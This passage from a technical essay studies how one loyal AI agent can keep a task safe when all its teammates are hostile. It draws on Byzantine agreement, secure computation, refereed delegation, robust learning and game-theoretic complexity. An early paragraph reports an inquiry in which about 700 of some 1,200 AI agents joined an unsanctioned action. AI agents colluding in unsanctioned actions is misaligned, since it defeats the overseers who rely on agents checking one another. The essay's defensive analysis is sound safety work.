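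The weak point is the assumption that agents fail independently. Agents often run copies of the same model, and a flaw in the model or a bad software update can change all the copies at once. Suppose that seven agents run one model, the eighth runs another, and there is a 1% chance that a shared fault turns all seven hostile. The probability that all but one are hostile is then about 1%, roughly 14,000 times what it would be if agents failed independently. Even a shared fault with a probability of one in a million would be more likely than seven independent failures.

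An inquiry by the evaluation group METR (2026) and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined one unsanctioned action, and that a single model was behind most of the activity (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). That is well short of all but one agent, but failures on this scale are hard to explain if agents fail independently.

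If all eight agents run the same model, however, a shared fault may turn all of them hostile, leaving none to protect the task. Suppose the fault occurs with probability 1% and then turns each agent hostile independently with probability 0.9. The overall probability is 0.38% that exactly seven agents turn hostile and 0.43% that all eight do. The all-but-one case therefore matters most for teams in which one member differs from the rest, perhaps because the designers wanted a safeguard against a shared fault.

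Pointing to common causes answers the objection about probability but does little to justify the maximin rule. In the earlier example, with a 1% chance of hostility, joint action is still worth 9.9 points on average, against 2 for acting alone. Acting alone is better only if a failed attempt loses more than 790 points.

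## The case that solvability depends on checks and powers, not on numbers

In the door game, the harm two antagonists can do depends on how many agents it takes to shut a door. Similarly, in many results from cryptography and distributed computing (the study of machines that work together over a network), the number of hostile members a group can tolerate depends on whether its members can sign their messages, check each other's work or act alone, and some methods need only one honest participant.

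### The Byzantine generals

The best-known of these results concerns agreement. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger and need a common plan, although some of them are traitors. The problem reduces to one commander sending an order to the other generals, its lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

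- all loyal lieutenants obey the same order;
- if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order it sent.

A traitor may do anything, including telling different generals different things. Computer scientists now call a machine that can fail in this way Byzantine.

If messages are unsigned, more than two thirds of the generals have to be loyal, so even one traitor among three is too many. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant 1 to attack, and lieutenant 2 reports that its own order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell which of them is the traitor. If the commander is loyal and lieutenant 2 is lying, lieutenant 1 has to attack. If the commander is the traitor and really did send two different orders, lieutenant 1 has the same information, so it still has to attack. But lieutenant 2 is then loyal, and by the same reasoning it has to obey its order to retreat. The two loyal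 lieutenants then act differently, which breaks the first condition.

The argument extends to larger groups. If some method let 3m generals cope with m traitors, three generals could each simulate m of them. One traitor among the three would control only m simulated generals, so the three could reach agreement despite the traitor, which is impossible. The minimum is therefore 3m + 1 generals, and Lamport and colleagues give a method that achieves it. A team of eight can cope with two traitors but not three. The same minimum applies to approximate agreement, such as having the generals attack within ten minutes of each other.

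Unforgeable signatures remove the ambiguity. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order to retreat, because the order would need the commander's signature. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can compare them and discover that the commander is a traitor. Both then follow a default they agreed on beforehand, such as retreating. With signatures, loyal generals can reach agreement no matter how many traitors there are.

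The original method for signed messages may need a great many of them, up to 5,040 for eight generals and six traitors. Dolev and Strong, in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, found methods in which the number grows much more slowly. For up to t traitors, their signature protocol works roughly as follows:

- In round 1, the commander signs its order and sends it to everyone.
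- In round r, an agent accepts an order only if it carries r different signatures, one of them the commander's. The agent then adds its own signature and sends the order to everyone in the next round, if there is one.
- After round t + 1, an agent that has accepted exactly one order obeys it. Any other agent follows the default.

The required number of signatures rises because traitors might hold back a second order until its recipient has no time to pass it on. If a loyal agent accepts an order before the last round, it forwards it and all the other loyal agents accept it too. An order accepted in the last round carries t + 1 signatures, at least one of them from a loyal agent that has already sent the order to everyone. All loyal agents therefore accept the same set of orders. Dolev and Strong also proved that no method can guarantee agreement in fewer than t + 1 rounds, whatever the messages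 contain.

### Agreement with nobody

None of this helps an agent whose teammates are all hostile. A single loyal lieutenant has no other loyal lieutenant to disagree with, and a single loyal commander has none to obey it. Lamport and colleagues call the problem "vacuous" for fewer than m + 2 generals, which includes the all-but-one case. The notes *Dolev Strong Broadcast Protocol* likewise state the theorem only for teams with at least two honest members.

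The lone agent needs a good decision rather than agreement. Lamport and colleagues make this a separate requirement: a small number of traitors should not be able to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. They don't define a bad plan, and in their solution the generals share their opinions and follow the majority. With seven traitors among eight generals, the traitors control the majority. Signatures cannot change that, since they prove who made a claim but not that it is true. The same limit applies to hardware, where a broken sensor may give meaningless readings and an agreement protocol only ensures that every processor uses the same ones.

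### What one honest party keeps in a joint computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from private inputs, such as the winner of a sealed-bid auction, without showing each other those inputs. *How to Play Any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) gave a general method. It protects privacy against any number of passive adversaries, which follow the protocol but pool everything they see. It requires an honest majority against malicious adversaries, which may do anything.

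The protection against passive adversaries comes from splitting each secret into pieces that reveal nothing unless someone has them all. Suppose three agents work with numbers from 0 to 99 and keep only the last two digits of any sum. An agent with the secret 42 picks 61 and 64 at random, gives one to each teammate and keeps 17, so that the three pieces add up to 142, which becomes 42. If the teammates combine their pieces they get 25, but without the third piece every secret is still equally likely. Goldreich and colleagues split permutations of five objects in the same way.

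To control malicious parties, the 1987 method requires each party to prove that every message it sends follows the protocol. The proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal only that the statement is true. An honest party can therefore reject a message that breaks the protocol, but it cannot force another party to send one. If a party stops, any majority can reconstruct its input and finish the computation on its behalf.

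In the all-but-one case, seven hostile parties out of eight could use this safeguard to read the honest party's input. A protocol that protects a lone honest party therefore has to leave the safeguard out, which lets any party halt the computation. As *Secure Multi-Party Computation without Agreement* explains, no general protocol can guarantee both completion and fairness without an honest majority. Fairness means that the hostile parties get the result only if the honest ones do too. Cryptographers therefore use a weaker definition of security, under which the honest party's input stays private and any result it accepts is correct, but it may get no result.

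Even the remaining guarantees can be of little use to a lone honest party. If eight agents compute the sum of their inputs, seven hostile ones can subtract their own and learn the eighth. This doesn't violate the definition of privacy, which protects only what the result doesn't reveal. An auction reveals less, since a hostile winner learns only that the honest bid was lower. Correctness is also limited, because hostile parties can choose any inputs they like. A correctly computed average of eight opinions may be useless if seven are lies.

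*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proved that the loss of fairness is unavoidable for the simple task of tossing a coin over a network. Suppose Alice encrypts a random bit and sends it to Bob, Bob replies with his own bit, and Alice then reveals the key. The coin is heads if the bits differ. Alice knows the result before Bob does, so if she wants heads and sees tails, she can refuse to reveal the key. Bob then has to toss his own coin, and Alice gets heads with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. If they repeat the exchange r times and take the majority, her advantage shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√r.

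Cleve showed that no protocol can remove the advantage completely. If two honest parties end up with the same bit with probability ½ + ε, then in any protocol of r rounds one party can shift the other's result by at least

ε / (4r + 1).

At every point in the protocol, each party has a default bit, which it would output if the other stopped then. The two defaults are independent before the first message but usually match by the end, so some messages must make a match more likely. A party that can see its own current bit can choose whether to quit before or after sending such a message. If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2, so with ten rounds a cheating party can raise the chance of its preferred result from 50% to at least 51.2%. A similar bound holds in larger groups when half the members are faulty.

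This doesn't affect the leaver in the door game, who tosses a coin in private and doesn't need anyone else to accept the result. It does matter when the task depends on a joint result, because hostile teammates can always prevent one. Secure computation can keep a lone agent from accepting a false result, but it can't make the task succeed.

### One honest worker and a referee

A client can get a stronger guarantee by hiring several workers to do the same computation. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a method that gives the client the correct answer if even one of the workers is honest. The method is known as refereed delegation, and the journal version of the paper is titled *Refereed Delegation of Computation* (2013). If the workers all agree, the client accepts their answer. If two of them disagree, a referee, who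 may be the client, finds the step where their computations diverge and checks only that step.

Suppose the job is to start from 1 and apply the rule "double it and add 1" eight times. The honest worker reports 511. The hostile worker makes an error at step 6 and reports 507.

| | Start | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest worker | 1 | 31 | 63 | 127 | 511 |
| Hostile worker | 1 | 31 | 63 | 126 | 507 |

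The referee asks both workers for their value at step 4. The values match, so the dispute began later. Their values differ at step 6 but match at step 5, so they first disagree at step 6. The referee doubles 63, adds 1, gets 127 and rejects the hostile worker's answer. It has asked about three steps and calculated only one of the eight. For a job of a million steps, it would have to ask about 20 steps and still calculate only one.

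Lying to the referee doesn't help the hostile worker. The part of the computation being examined always starts with a value both workers accept and ends with one they dispute. Halving it repeatedly leaves a single step where the workers agree on the input but not the output, and the honest worker's output is correct. In a real program the values may take up gigabytes, so the workers send hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. A collision-resistant hash makes it practically impossible to find two sets of data with the same fingerprint, so a worker can't change its data after sending the hash.

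If seven of eight workers are hostile and collude on a wrong answer, a majority vote accepts it by seven to one. A referee treats the seven identical answers as one and needs only a single dispute to reject it. If all seven give different wrong answers, the referee needs at most seven disputes, because each one eliminates at least one liar and the honest worker never loses.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted the method to training and running neural networks. Their referee first finds the training step where two workers diverge, and then the operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The workers save checkpoints along the way and repeat only the disputed stretch in more detail. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat at most

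1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … = 1/19

of the training, or about 5%.

The method requires honest workers to get exactly the same results, which ordinary software doesn't ensure. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Different chips may add in a different order, so two honest workers could appear to contradict each other. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order. On one type of graphics chip, it made training a language model with a billion parameters take 67% longer, and training a much smaller model take about four times as long. At least two workers also have to do the whole job. The method still takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof that a single worker ran the program correctly, which takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

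If every worker is dishonest, the referee rejects all but one and accepts that worker's wrong answer. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend choosing workers that are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, as workers using the same data centre might.

For some tasks, a worker can prove that its own answer is correct, and then no rival worker is needed. For example, the largest flow that a network of pipes can carry equals the capacity of its tightest bottleneck, so a worker that supplies both a flow and a bottleneck of the same size has proved that the flow is the largest possible. *Supervised Distributed Computing* (Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks for large jobs made up of many dependent tasks. Its method tolerates any constant fraction of hostile workers below 1, whereas an earlier method tolerated at most a twelfth, even when the tasks formed a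 simple chain.

A supervisor assigns workers to each task at random, one after another. An honest worker first looks for a correct output from an earlier worker and does the task only if it finds none, so honest workers perform each task little more than once on average. If seven eighths of the workers are hostile, the chance that 100 random draws include no honest worker is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or less than 2 in a million.

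The proof assumes, however, that honest workers are always available. A lone honest worker is sometimes busy, and then everyone the supervisor can choose is hostile. The theorem therefore covers teams with a small honest minority, but not a team with exactly one honest member. That member could still do all the tasks in turn, but more slowly than a team working in parallel.

### Learning from mostly false data

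A learner that estimates something from reports cannot check them by rerunning a program. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, consider a data set in which only a fraction α of the points are real and the rest may be anything. If half the points are false, they can be a copy of the real ones shifted by some distance. No method can then tell which half is real, so none can reliably give a single right answer.

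It may still be possible to give a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right. False data close to the real data do limited harm, and those farther away form separate clusters. A false cluster is as plausible as the real one only if it has about as many points, so if a fraction α of the data is real, there is room for only about 1/α such clusters. For estimating an average, *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) gives a list whose length is at most a constant times 1/α.

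Suppose eight sensors each report 100 temperatures, and only one is honest. Its readings centre on 20 degrees, while those of the seven hostile sensors cluster just as tightly around 5, 10, 15, 25, 30, 35 and 40. The data support all eight answers equally well. If the learner also has one reading of 19.6 from a trusted thermometer that is rarely wrong by more than two degrees, it can pick out 20. In general, Charikar and colleagues expect the number of trusted points needed to choose among m candidates to grow only with the logarithm of m.

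The list also becomes less accurate as the fraction of real data, α, shrinks. The error grows roughly as σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the real data. If one eighth of the data is real, the error is about 2.8σ, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

An agent among hostile informants could use its own observations as the trusted points, so even a little independent perception can be very useful. But the list contains the truth only if some of the reports are real. If every informant is hostile, α is 0, and the agent can rely only on its own observations.

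### Antagonists that can only talk

The sensors can misreport the temperature but can't change it, which makes them much less dangerous than an antagonist that can shut a door. Antagonists are message-only if their choices affect what the protagonist hears but not its rewards or the next state. Let u be the most the protagonist can earn with a policy that ignores their messages. Its security value is exactly u, however many antagonists there are.

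The cooperating agent can guarantee u on average by following the best policy that ignores messages. What the antagonists send doesn't affect its first action, the reward or the next state, so it doesn't affect the second action either, and so on to the end. The agent therefore earns u on average whatever they send. It can't guarantee more, because the antagonists can send the same fixed message at every step. Every policy then chooses actions just as some policy that ignores messages would, and so earns at most u on average.

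In a third version of the door game, one door is locked at random. The leaver's two teammates know which one, but they can only shout. With loyal teammates, the leaver always gets out. Hostile teammates can send a leaver that believes them to the locked door every time, but a leaver that ignores them still has a 1/2 chance of getting out. If the leaver can see the locks for itself, the value rises to 1, whatever its teammates shout.

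Seeing the locks helps because it raises what the leaver can earn alone. A method for checking other agents' answers does not guarantee the same gain, because hostile teammates can decline to give any answers. When all but one agent is hostile, such a method is more useful to a client outside the team, who can use it to find the one honest member. When fewer agents are hostile, it also helps the agents themselves, because an agent that can check answers can use a loyal teammate's work without knowing which teammates are loyal.

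There is no similar guaranteed minimum when antagonists can block actions. In version 2 of the door game, neither a signature nor a referee will open the door.

Whether hostile agents can only talk or can also block depends on the setting. A traitor that relays other agents' messages can withhold them, and Lamport and colleagues note that there is no guarantee when two loyal lieutenants can communicate only through traitors. Signatures make changes to a message detectable but can't recover a message that was withheld. Antagonists can also block an agent by flooding a channel it needs. The proof also assumes that the agent can distinguish messages from its own observations and disregard the messages. Experiments would have to test whether a language model can do this.

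### The parts that have to be trustworthy

These methods seem to tolerate so many hostile agents partly because the count excludes their trusted parts. The table shows the number of hostile agents tolerated and the trusted parts for a group of eight.

| Method | Hostile members tolerated | What has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with unsigned messages | 2 | Message delivery and the identity of each sender |
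| Agreement with signed messages | 6 (trivial with 7) | Message delivery, signatures and the list of keys |
| Secure computation that always finishes | 3 | The cryptography |
| Secure computation that may stop early | 7 | The cryptography |
| Refereed delegation | 7 | The referee and its copy of the program |
| Learning with a few trusted points | 7 | The trusted points |

Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that unforgeable signatures "can never be guaranteed". A signature is a piece of data that a faulty machine might produce by chance, so designers can make forgery very unlikely but not impossible. The agents must also know each other's public keys, which they use to check signatures, before the protocol starts. If hostile agents hand out the keys, they can pose as anyone. Roughgarden, in *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #2*, lists advance knowledge of the keys among the assumptions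 of the Dolev–Strong protocol, along with a fixed and known set of participants, a shared clock and messages that arrive on time.

Using the same signatures repeatedly brings further risks. An attack order signed on Monday still has a valid signature on Tuesday, so Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering the messages. *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* proves that some guarantees that hold for a single run fail when a group runs such protocols several times, in sequence or at the same time.

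The referee is a larger exception. In refereed delegation with eight workers, seven of them hostile, the referee and one worker are honest, which makes two honest participants out of nine. A hostile referee could accept any answer, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply when all but one participant is hostile. The scheme of Augustine and colleagues requires even more trust, because the supervisor, the source of the input and the destination for the output must all be trustworthy.

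Still, a referee needs only one honest worker and only has to be able to repeat a single operation itself, whereas a majority vote among eight workers requires five honest ones, each able to train the whole model. Protecting one simple checker from faults and attacks should be much easier than protecting five full-sized workers, although a referee only helps with tasks whose steps someone can check.

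## How hard the lone agent's guarantee is to compute

An agent can use its security value only if the agent or its designers can find a policy that guarantees it. Finding one is routine for a single round with a few agents, but the computation required grows very quickly with the number of antagonists and also depends on what they can tell one another during the task.

### A linear program and its size

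Let p(a) be the probability of the protagonist's action a, and b a joint action of the antagonists. The linear program for one round is

maximise V
subject to Σₐ p(a) · r(a, b) ≥ V for every b,
Σₐ p(a) = 1, and p(a) ≥ 0 for every a.

The linear program has one unknown for each of the protagonist's actions, plus V, and one inequality for each joint action of the antagonists. In version 1 of the door game, where shutting a door takes two agents, the two antagonists have nine joint actions. Seven of them leave both doors open and require only that V ≤ 1. The other two each shut one door and give the conditions V ≤ 1 − p and V ≤ p, where p is the leaver's probability of choosing door A. Adding these gives 2V ≤ 1, so no policy guarantees more than the 1/2 that the coin toss does.

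The sum gives the two inequalities equal weight, and these weights are also the shared coin's probabilities, which are the antagonists' best strategy. Every linear program has a companion program, called its dual, whose solution is a set of weights proving that no larger V is possible. Solving the program therefore gives both the protagonist's policy and the most damaging plan against it.

Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. When Hansen and colleagues wrote about these games in 2008, nobody knew whether the number of arithmetic steps had to depend on how many digits the payoffs have. OpenAI settled the question in November 2026 with an algorithm whose step count doesn't depend on the number of digits, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

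But the input here is the payoff table, which has a column for every joint action of the antagonists. If every agent has six actions, as in Phan and colleagues' simulated factory, the table for a single state grows as follows.

| Agents | Joint actions of the antagonists | Entries in the table | Storage at 8 bytes an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 216 | 1.7 kilobytes |
| 8 | 279,936 | 1.7 million | 13 megabytes |
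| 16 | about 4.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.8 trillion | 23 terabytes |

The guarantee is practical to compute for eight agents. The experiments in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* included games with five players and 30 actions per player, where four players acting together have 810,000 joint actions. A method that begins by solving this kind of linear program solved every game in the test within the one-hour limit for each. With sixteen agents, the table for a single state would nearly fill a 24-terabyte hard disk, and a task may have many states.

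A task with many rounds needs a program for every state, and Shapley's procedure solves all of them again on each pass. With a discount factor of 0.95, it takes about 135 passes to cut the initial error by a factor of 1,000. A faster method exists for games in which the agents move one at a time and see everything that happens. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games of that type. It does not cover the factory, where the agents move simultaneously and see only their own tasks.

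### Avoiding the full table

The table needs far fewer columns when the reward depends only on how many antagonists take each action, not on which ones do. Seven antagonists with six actions each then need 792 columns instead of 279,936, and fifteen need 15,504. The door game meets this condition because it makes no difference which antagonist leans on which door.

Even without such symmetry, the antagonists need only a few of their joint actions. A theorem of Shapley and Snow, which Hansen and colleagues use in their proofs, shows that an opponent never has to mix more actions than the other player has. Against a protagonist with six actions, the seven antagonists have an optimal plan that uses at most six of their 279,936 joint actions, but the difficulty is finding them.

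One way is to begin with a few joint actions, solve the small program, find the joint action that does the most harm to the resulting policy, add it, and repeat. The program's V is the security value once no joint action can push the reward below it. In version 1, suppose the program begins with one column, in which both antagonists lean on A. The leaver then always chooses B and expects to get out for certain. The most damaging reply is for both antagonists to lean on B, and once that column is added, the solution is the coin toss. No other reply does more harm, so two of the nine columns are enough.

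This only moves the work into finding the most damaging reply, which can itself be very hard. Suppose each antagonist puts on a red, green or blue hat, and a fixed network determines which of them are neighbours. The protagonist names a pair of neighbours and earns 1 if their hats match. If the antagonists can choose their hats so that no neighbours match, the protagonist's security value is 0. If they can't, some pair always matches, and the protagonist earns at least 1/m on average by naming one of the m pairs at random. Deciding whether the security value is 0 therefore means deciding whether three colours are enough to keep all neighbours from matching. That problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class NP, including thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems for which no such method is known.

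The rules of the hat game fit in a short paragraph, but its payoff table has 3ᴺ⁻¹ columns. The security value is easy to compute relative to the size of the table but, in general, hard relative to the length of the rules. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* avoids the table by assuming that the expected payoff can be calculated quickly when every player randomises independently. The hat game meets that condition and is still hard. Designers who want a policy for a large team have to use the task's structure or settle for an approximation, as QMixMax does.

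### Antagonists without a shared plan

The threat value is much harder to compute than the security value, even though antagonists without a shared coin are weaker. In version 1, for example, the two antagonists without the coin can hold the leaver only to its threat value of 3/4, instead of 1/2.

The linear program fails when the antagonists act independently, because their probabilities multiply. If they lean on door A with probabilities x and y, it is shut with probability xy, and a linear program cannot include a product of two unknowns. A game from Hansen and colleagues shows how acting independently changes the threat value. Two antagonists each decide whether to work or to stop, and the protagonist bets that both are working, that the first has stopped or that the second has stopped. It earns 1 if the bet is right. With a shared plan, the antagonists pick at random between both working,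 only the first stopping and only the second stopping, so each bet wins with probability 1/3. Without a shared plan, each works with some probability x, and the bets win with probabilities x², 1 − x and 1 − x. The antagonists do best when these are equal, at x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, which gives a threat value of about 0.382.

That number is irrational, while a linear program with whole-number payoffs always has a solution in fractions. Even deciding whether a three-player threat value is at most 0 is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution, according to the catalogue *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024).

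An approximation would usually be enough, but it is also hard to compute. In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved that approximating the threat value to within 3/n² is NP-hard in a game with three players and n actions each, even if every payoff is 0 or 1. They studied threat values because these set the punishments in repeated games, where players keep to an agreement if the others can hold anyone who breaks it to that player's threat value from then on.

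Their proof also uses a network and three colours. Two antagonists each name one of the network's n nodes and a colour for it. The protagonist picks one antagonist and guesses which node it named. The protagonist earns 1 if the guess is right, if the antagonists give the same node different colours, or if they give neighbouring nodes the same colour.

If three colours are enough for the network, the antagonists can memorise a valid colouring, and each can name a random node with its colour in that colouring. They never expose themselves, and the protagonist's guess is right with probability 1/n. If three colours aren't enough and an antagonist names some node with probability at least 1/n + 1/(3n²), the protagonist earns at least that much by guessing that node. If neither antagonist favours a node this much, every pair of nodes comes up with probability at least 4/(9n²). Since no colouring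 is valid, the antagonists expose themselves at least that often, and for n of 4 or more the protagonist again earns at least 1/n + 1/(3n²) by guessing at random. A method that distinguishes 1/n from 1/n + 1/(3n²) would therefore solve the colouring problem.

The security value in this same game is easy to compute, because it is 1/n for every network. Two antagonists with a shared plan don't need a colouring. They can agree on one random node and both call it red, so they never expose themselves and the protagonist's guess is right with probability 1/n. The protagonist can secure 1/n by guessing at random. The threat value is hard to compute because the antagonists must act consistently without a shared signal, whereas the lone agent's guarantee is computed as if they can already coordinate.

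For the same reason, the lone agent can't guarantee the threat value. To be sure of 3/4 on average in version 1, the leaver has to know how likely each antagonist is to lean on each door and then choose the better door. A leaver that faces the same independent antagonists many times might learn these probabilities, but an agent that plans for the worst case doesn't need to compute a threat value.

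### How close an approximation can get

Hansen and colleagues showed that even much coarser approximations are NP-hard. They copy each action many times, which adds actions without changing the threat value. With n⁹ copies of each action, the game has M = n¹⁰ actions per player, so an error of 3/n² equals 3/M^0.2. The same method shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of at most 1/n^ε, for any fixed ε above 0, unless P = NP.

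They also found a method that gets within any fixed error ε in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n raised to a multiple of (log n)/ε². It works because each antagonist loses little by picking uniformly from a short list of actions, with repeats allowed. A list of about (ln n)/(2ε²) entries is enough, so a computer can try every combination of lists, though this would take a long time. For two antagonists with ten actions each and an error of 0.1, *Team-maxmin equilibrium* reports more than 2⁸⁷ combinations.

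A polynomial-time method is also unlikely for a fixed error, at least one below about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eickmeyer, Hansen and Verbin (2012), in *Approximating the minmax value of 3-player games within a constant*, proved that such a method would detect planted cliques, which are groups of nodes that someone has secretly linked to one another in an otherwise random network of n nodes. The known fast methods find these cliques only if they have about √n nodes or more. This evidence is weaker than NP-hardness because it depends on nobody finding a better way to detect them.

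The threat value is easier to compute when the protagonist has few actions. If it has k actions, the methods of Hansen and colleagues take time that grows as n to a multiple of k, which is polynomial for any fixed k. If the protagonist has two actions and faces two antagonists, and every payoff is 0 or 1, as in the door game, the threat value is always 0, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, and a computer can find it in a single pass over the table.

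Hansen and colleagues argued that the exponent has to grow with k, assuming that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved that assumption, so their argument no longer holds. The NP-hardness results never used the assumption and still hold. The disproof doesn't yet help anyone compute a threat value. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that a similar algorithm, which OpenAI announced the same week, amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

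### What a group loses by not coordinating

Most research on these games takes the group's point of view, so its terms can mislead. In a team-maxmin equilibrium (*Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, von Stengel and Koller, 1997), "the team" is a group of players with identical payoffs and "the adversary" is the single player against them. When all but one agent is hostile, the hostile agents are therefore "the team", and the lone agent still pursuing the original task is "the adversary".

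In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the members of the group choose independent mixed strategies that maximise their worst-case payoff. The lone agent's payoff at this equilibrium is the threat value. In version 1, the antagonists' payoff is the chance that the leaver stays inside, which is 1/4 at this equilibrium. If they could coordinate with a shared coin, it would be 1/2, so acting independently halves their payoff.

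*Team-maxmin equilibrium* proves that if each of N players has m actions and no payoff is negative, a group of N − 1 loses at most a factor of mᴺ⁻² in this way. Given any shared plan, one member can independently play each action with the same probability as in the plan, while each of the others chooses evenly and independently among the actions the plan might assign it. If the plan uses some joint action with probability q, the members then play it with probability at least q/mᴺ⁻², because the first member plays its part with probability at least q and each of the N − 2 others does so with probability at least 1/m.

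The loss can be that large. Suppose one leaver chooses between two doors, and a door stays shut only if all seven antagonists lean on it. If the antagonists choose a door with a shared coin, they keep the leaver in half the time. If each flips a separate coin, they all pick the leaver's door with probability 1/128, so the leaver's chance of getting out rises from 1/2 to 127/128. The antagonists' chance of keeping the leaver in falls by a factor of 64, which is exactly 2⁶.

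In games with random payoffs, though, the same researchers found hardly any loss. The ratio was close to 1 even with five players, and about 1.15 in three-player games with many actions. In these games, antagonists seldom all need to take exactly the same action to do harm, as they sometimes must in sabotage. To limit the damage from uncoordinated antagonists, a designer would do better to make each harmful act require several agents at once than to rely on their lack of coordination alone.

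### When the antagonists see different things

Once agents have private information, agreeing on a plan beforehand is different from talking during the task. Suppose a fourth agent, a lookout, joins the two antagonists in version 1. The lookout sees which door the leaver is heading for but can't touch the doors. The table shows the leaver's chance of getting out if all three teammates are hostile. It also shows how hard such values are to compute in general, which *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) established.

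| What the antagonists can do | Leaver's chance | Difficulty in general |
|---|---|---|
| Talk before and during the task | 0 | Polynomial in the size of the game tree |
| Agree on a plan beforehand only | 1/2 | FNP-hard |
| Neither | 3/4 | FNP-hard |

FNP-hardness is the counterpart of NP-hardness for problems that ask for a solution instead of a yes or no. The strongest antagonists are again the easiest to plan against. If they can talk throughout, they act as one player that remembers everything any of them has seen, and a linear program about as large as the game tree gives the protagonist's best policy. Antagonists who can't talk throughout act as one player that keeps forgetting, because the others choose without knowing what the lookout saw.

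The row with a value of 1/2 is the exception, because that value is hard to compute even from a complete game tree. It is the lone agent's security value if its teammates can't talk during the task. Each antagonist's plan has to specify an action for everything it might observe, so an antagonist with six actions and ten possible observations has 6¹⁰ plans, about 60 million. Celli and Gatti avoid listing them all by adding plans one at a time, as in the method above for the door game, but they also show that finding the best plan to add is hard even to approximate closely. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* points out that there are efficient algorithms for groups whose members have nearly the same information.

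A protagonist can always plan as if the antagonists could talk to each other during play. The resulting guarantee holds even if they can't, because antagonists who can talk can still do everything they could do without talking. But the guarantee may be far too low. In the door game with a lookout, it is 0, although the leaver can get an even chance by tossing a coin if the lookout can't pass on what it sees. In the random games that Celli and Gatti tried, the antagonists gained very little from talking during play.

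Even the polynomial case is impractical to compute for long tasks, because the game tree is too large. Eight factory agents with six actions each have 6⁸ joint actions at each step, which gives about 10³¹¹ possible histories over 50 steps.

### Equilibria are a different question

Much of the recent work on these games concerns Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In a zero-sum game against one opponent, a player's equilibrium strategy is also a maximin policy, but with several independent antagonists it may not be. In version 1, it is a Nash equilibrium if both antagonists always lean on A and the leaver always takes B. Neither antagonist gains by moving because it can't shut B alone, and the leaver can't do better because it already gets out every time. But always taking B guarantees the leaver nothing, since the antagonists could both move to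 B and shut it.

Computing a Nash equilibrium to high precision is also harder than solving a linear program. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* proved in 2023 that when a group plays against a single player, the problem is complete for a class called CLS, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. For problems in CLS, a fixed-point argument and a local-search argument each guarantee that a solution exists. Results from cryptography suggest that no fast algorithm solves all of these problems, as *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024) explains. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, showed that the problem is CLS-complete even with two players against one, and that the only equilibrium of such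 a game can have irrational probabilities.

*The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) proves that the problem is just as hard in some games where all the players want the same thing, so the conflict between the sides isn't what makes it hard. Moderate precision takes much less computation. For one player against a group, the 2023 paper gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks, so the hardness appears when the error has to be exponentially small.

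The problem becomes harder once both sides have at least two independent members. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved that finding an equilibrium with two players against two is complete for PPAD, a larger class, which makes it as hard as finding equilibria in games of every kind. This holds even if the permitted error shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game. In a team of eight whose members all randomise independently, equilibria are therefore hardest to find when two to six agents are hostile, and easier to find when only one is hostile or only one is loyal.

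## Whether an agent can learn from training against all the others

When the payoff table is too large to solve, designers can train the agent in a simulation with hostile teammates. Neural networks replace the table, and a calculation that needs less computing replaces the exact minimum over the teammates' joint actions. M3DDPG (2019) and QMixMax (2020) train each agent as though it were the only loyal one, and agents trained by either method did badly in later tests. Simpler training with the same number of hostile teammates sometimes worked well, so the difficulty of the task does not fully explain the failures.

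### One small step towards the worst case

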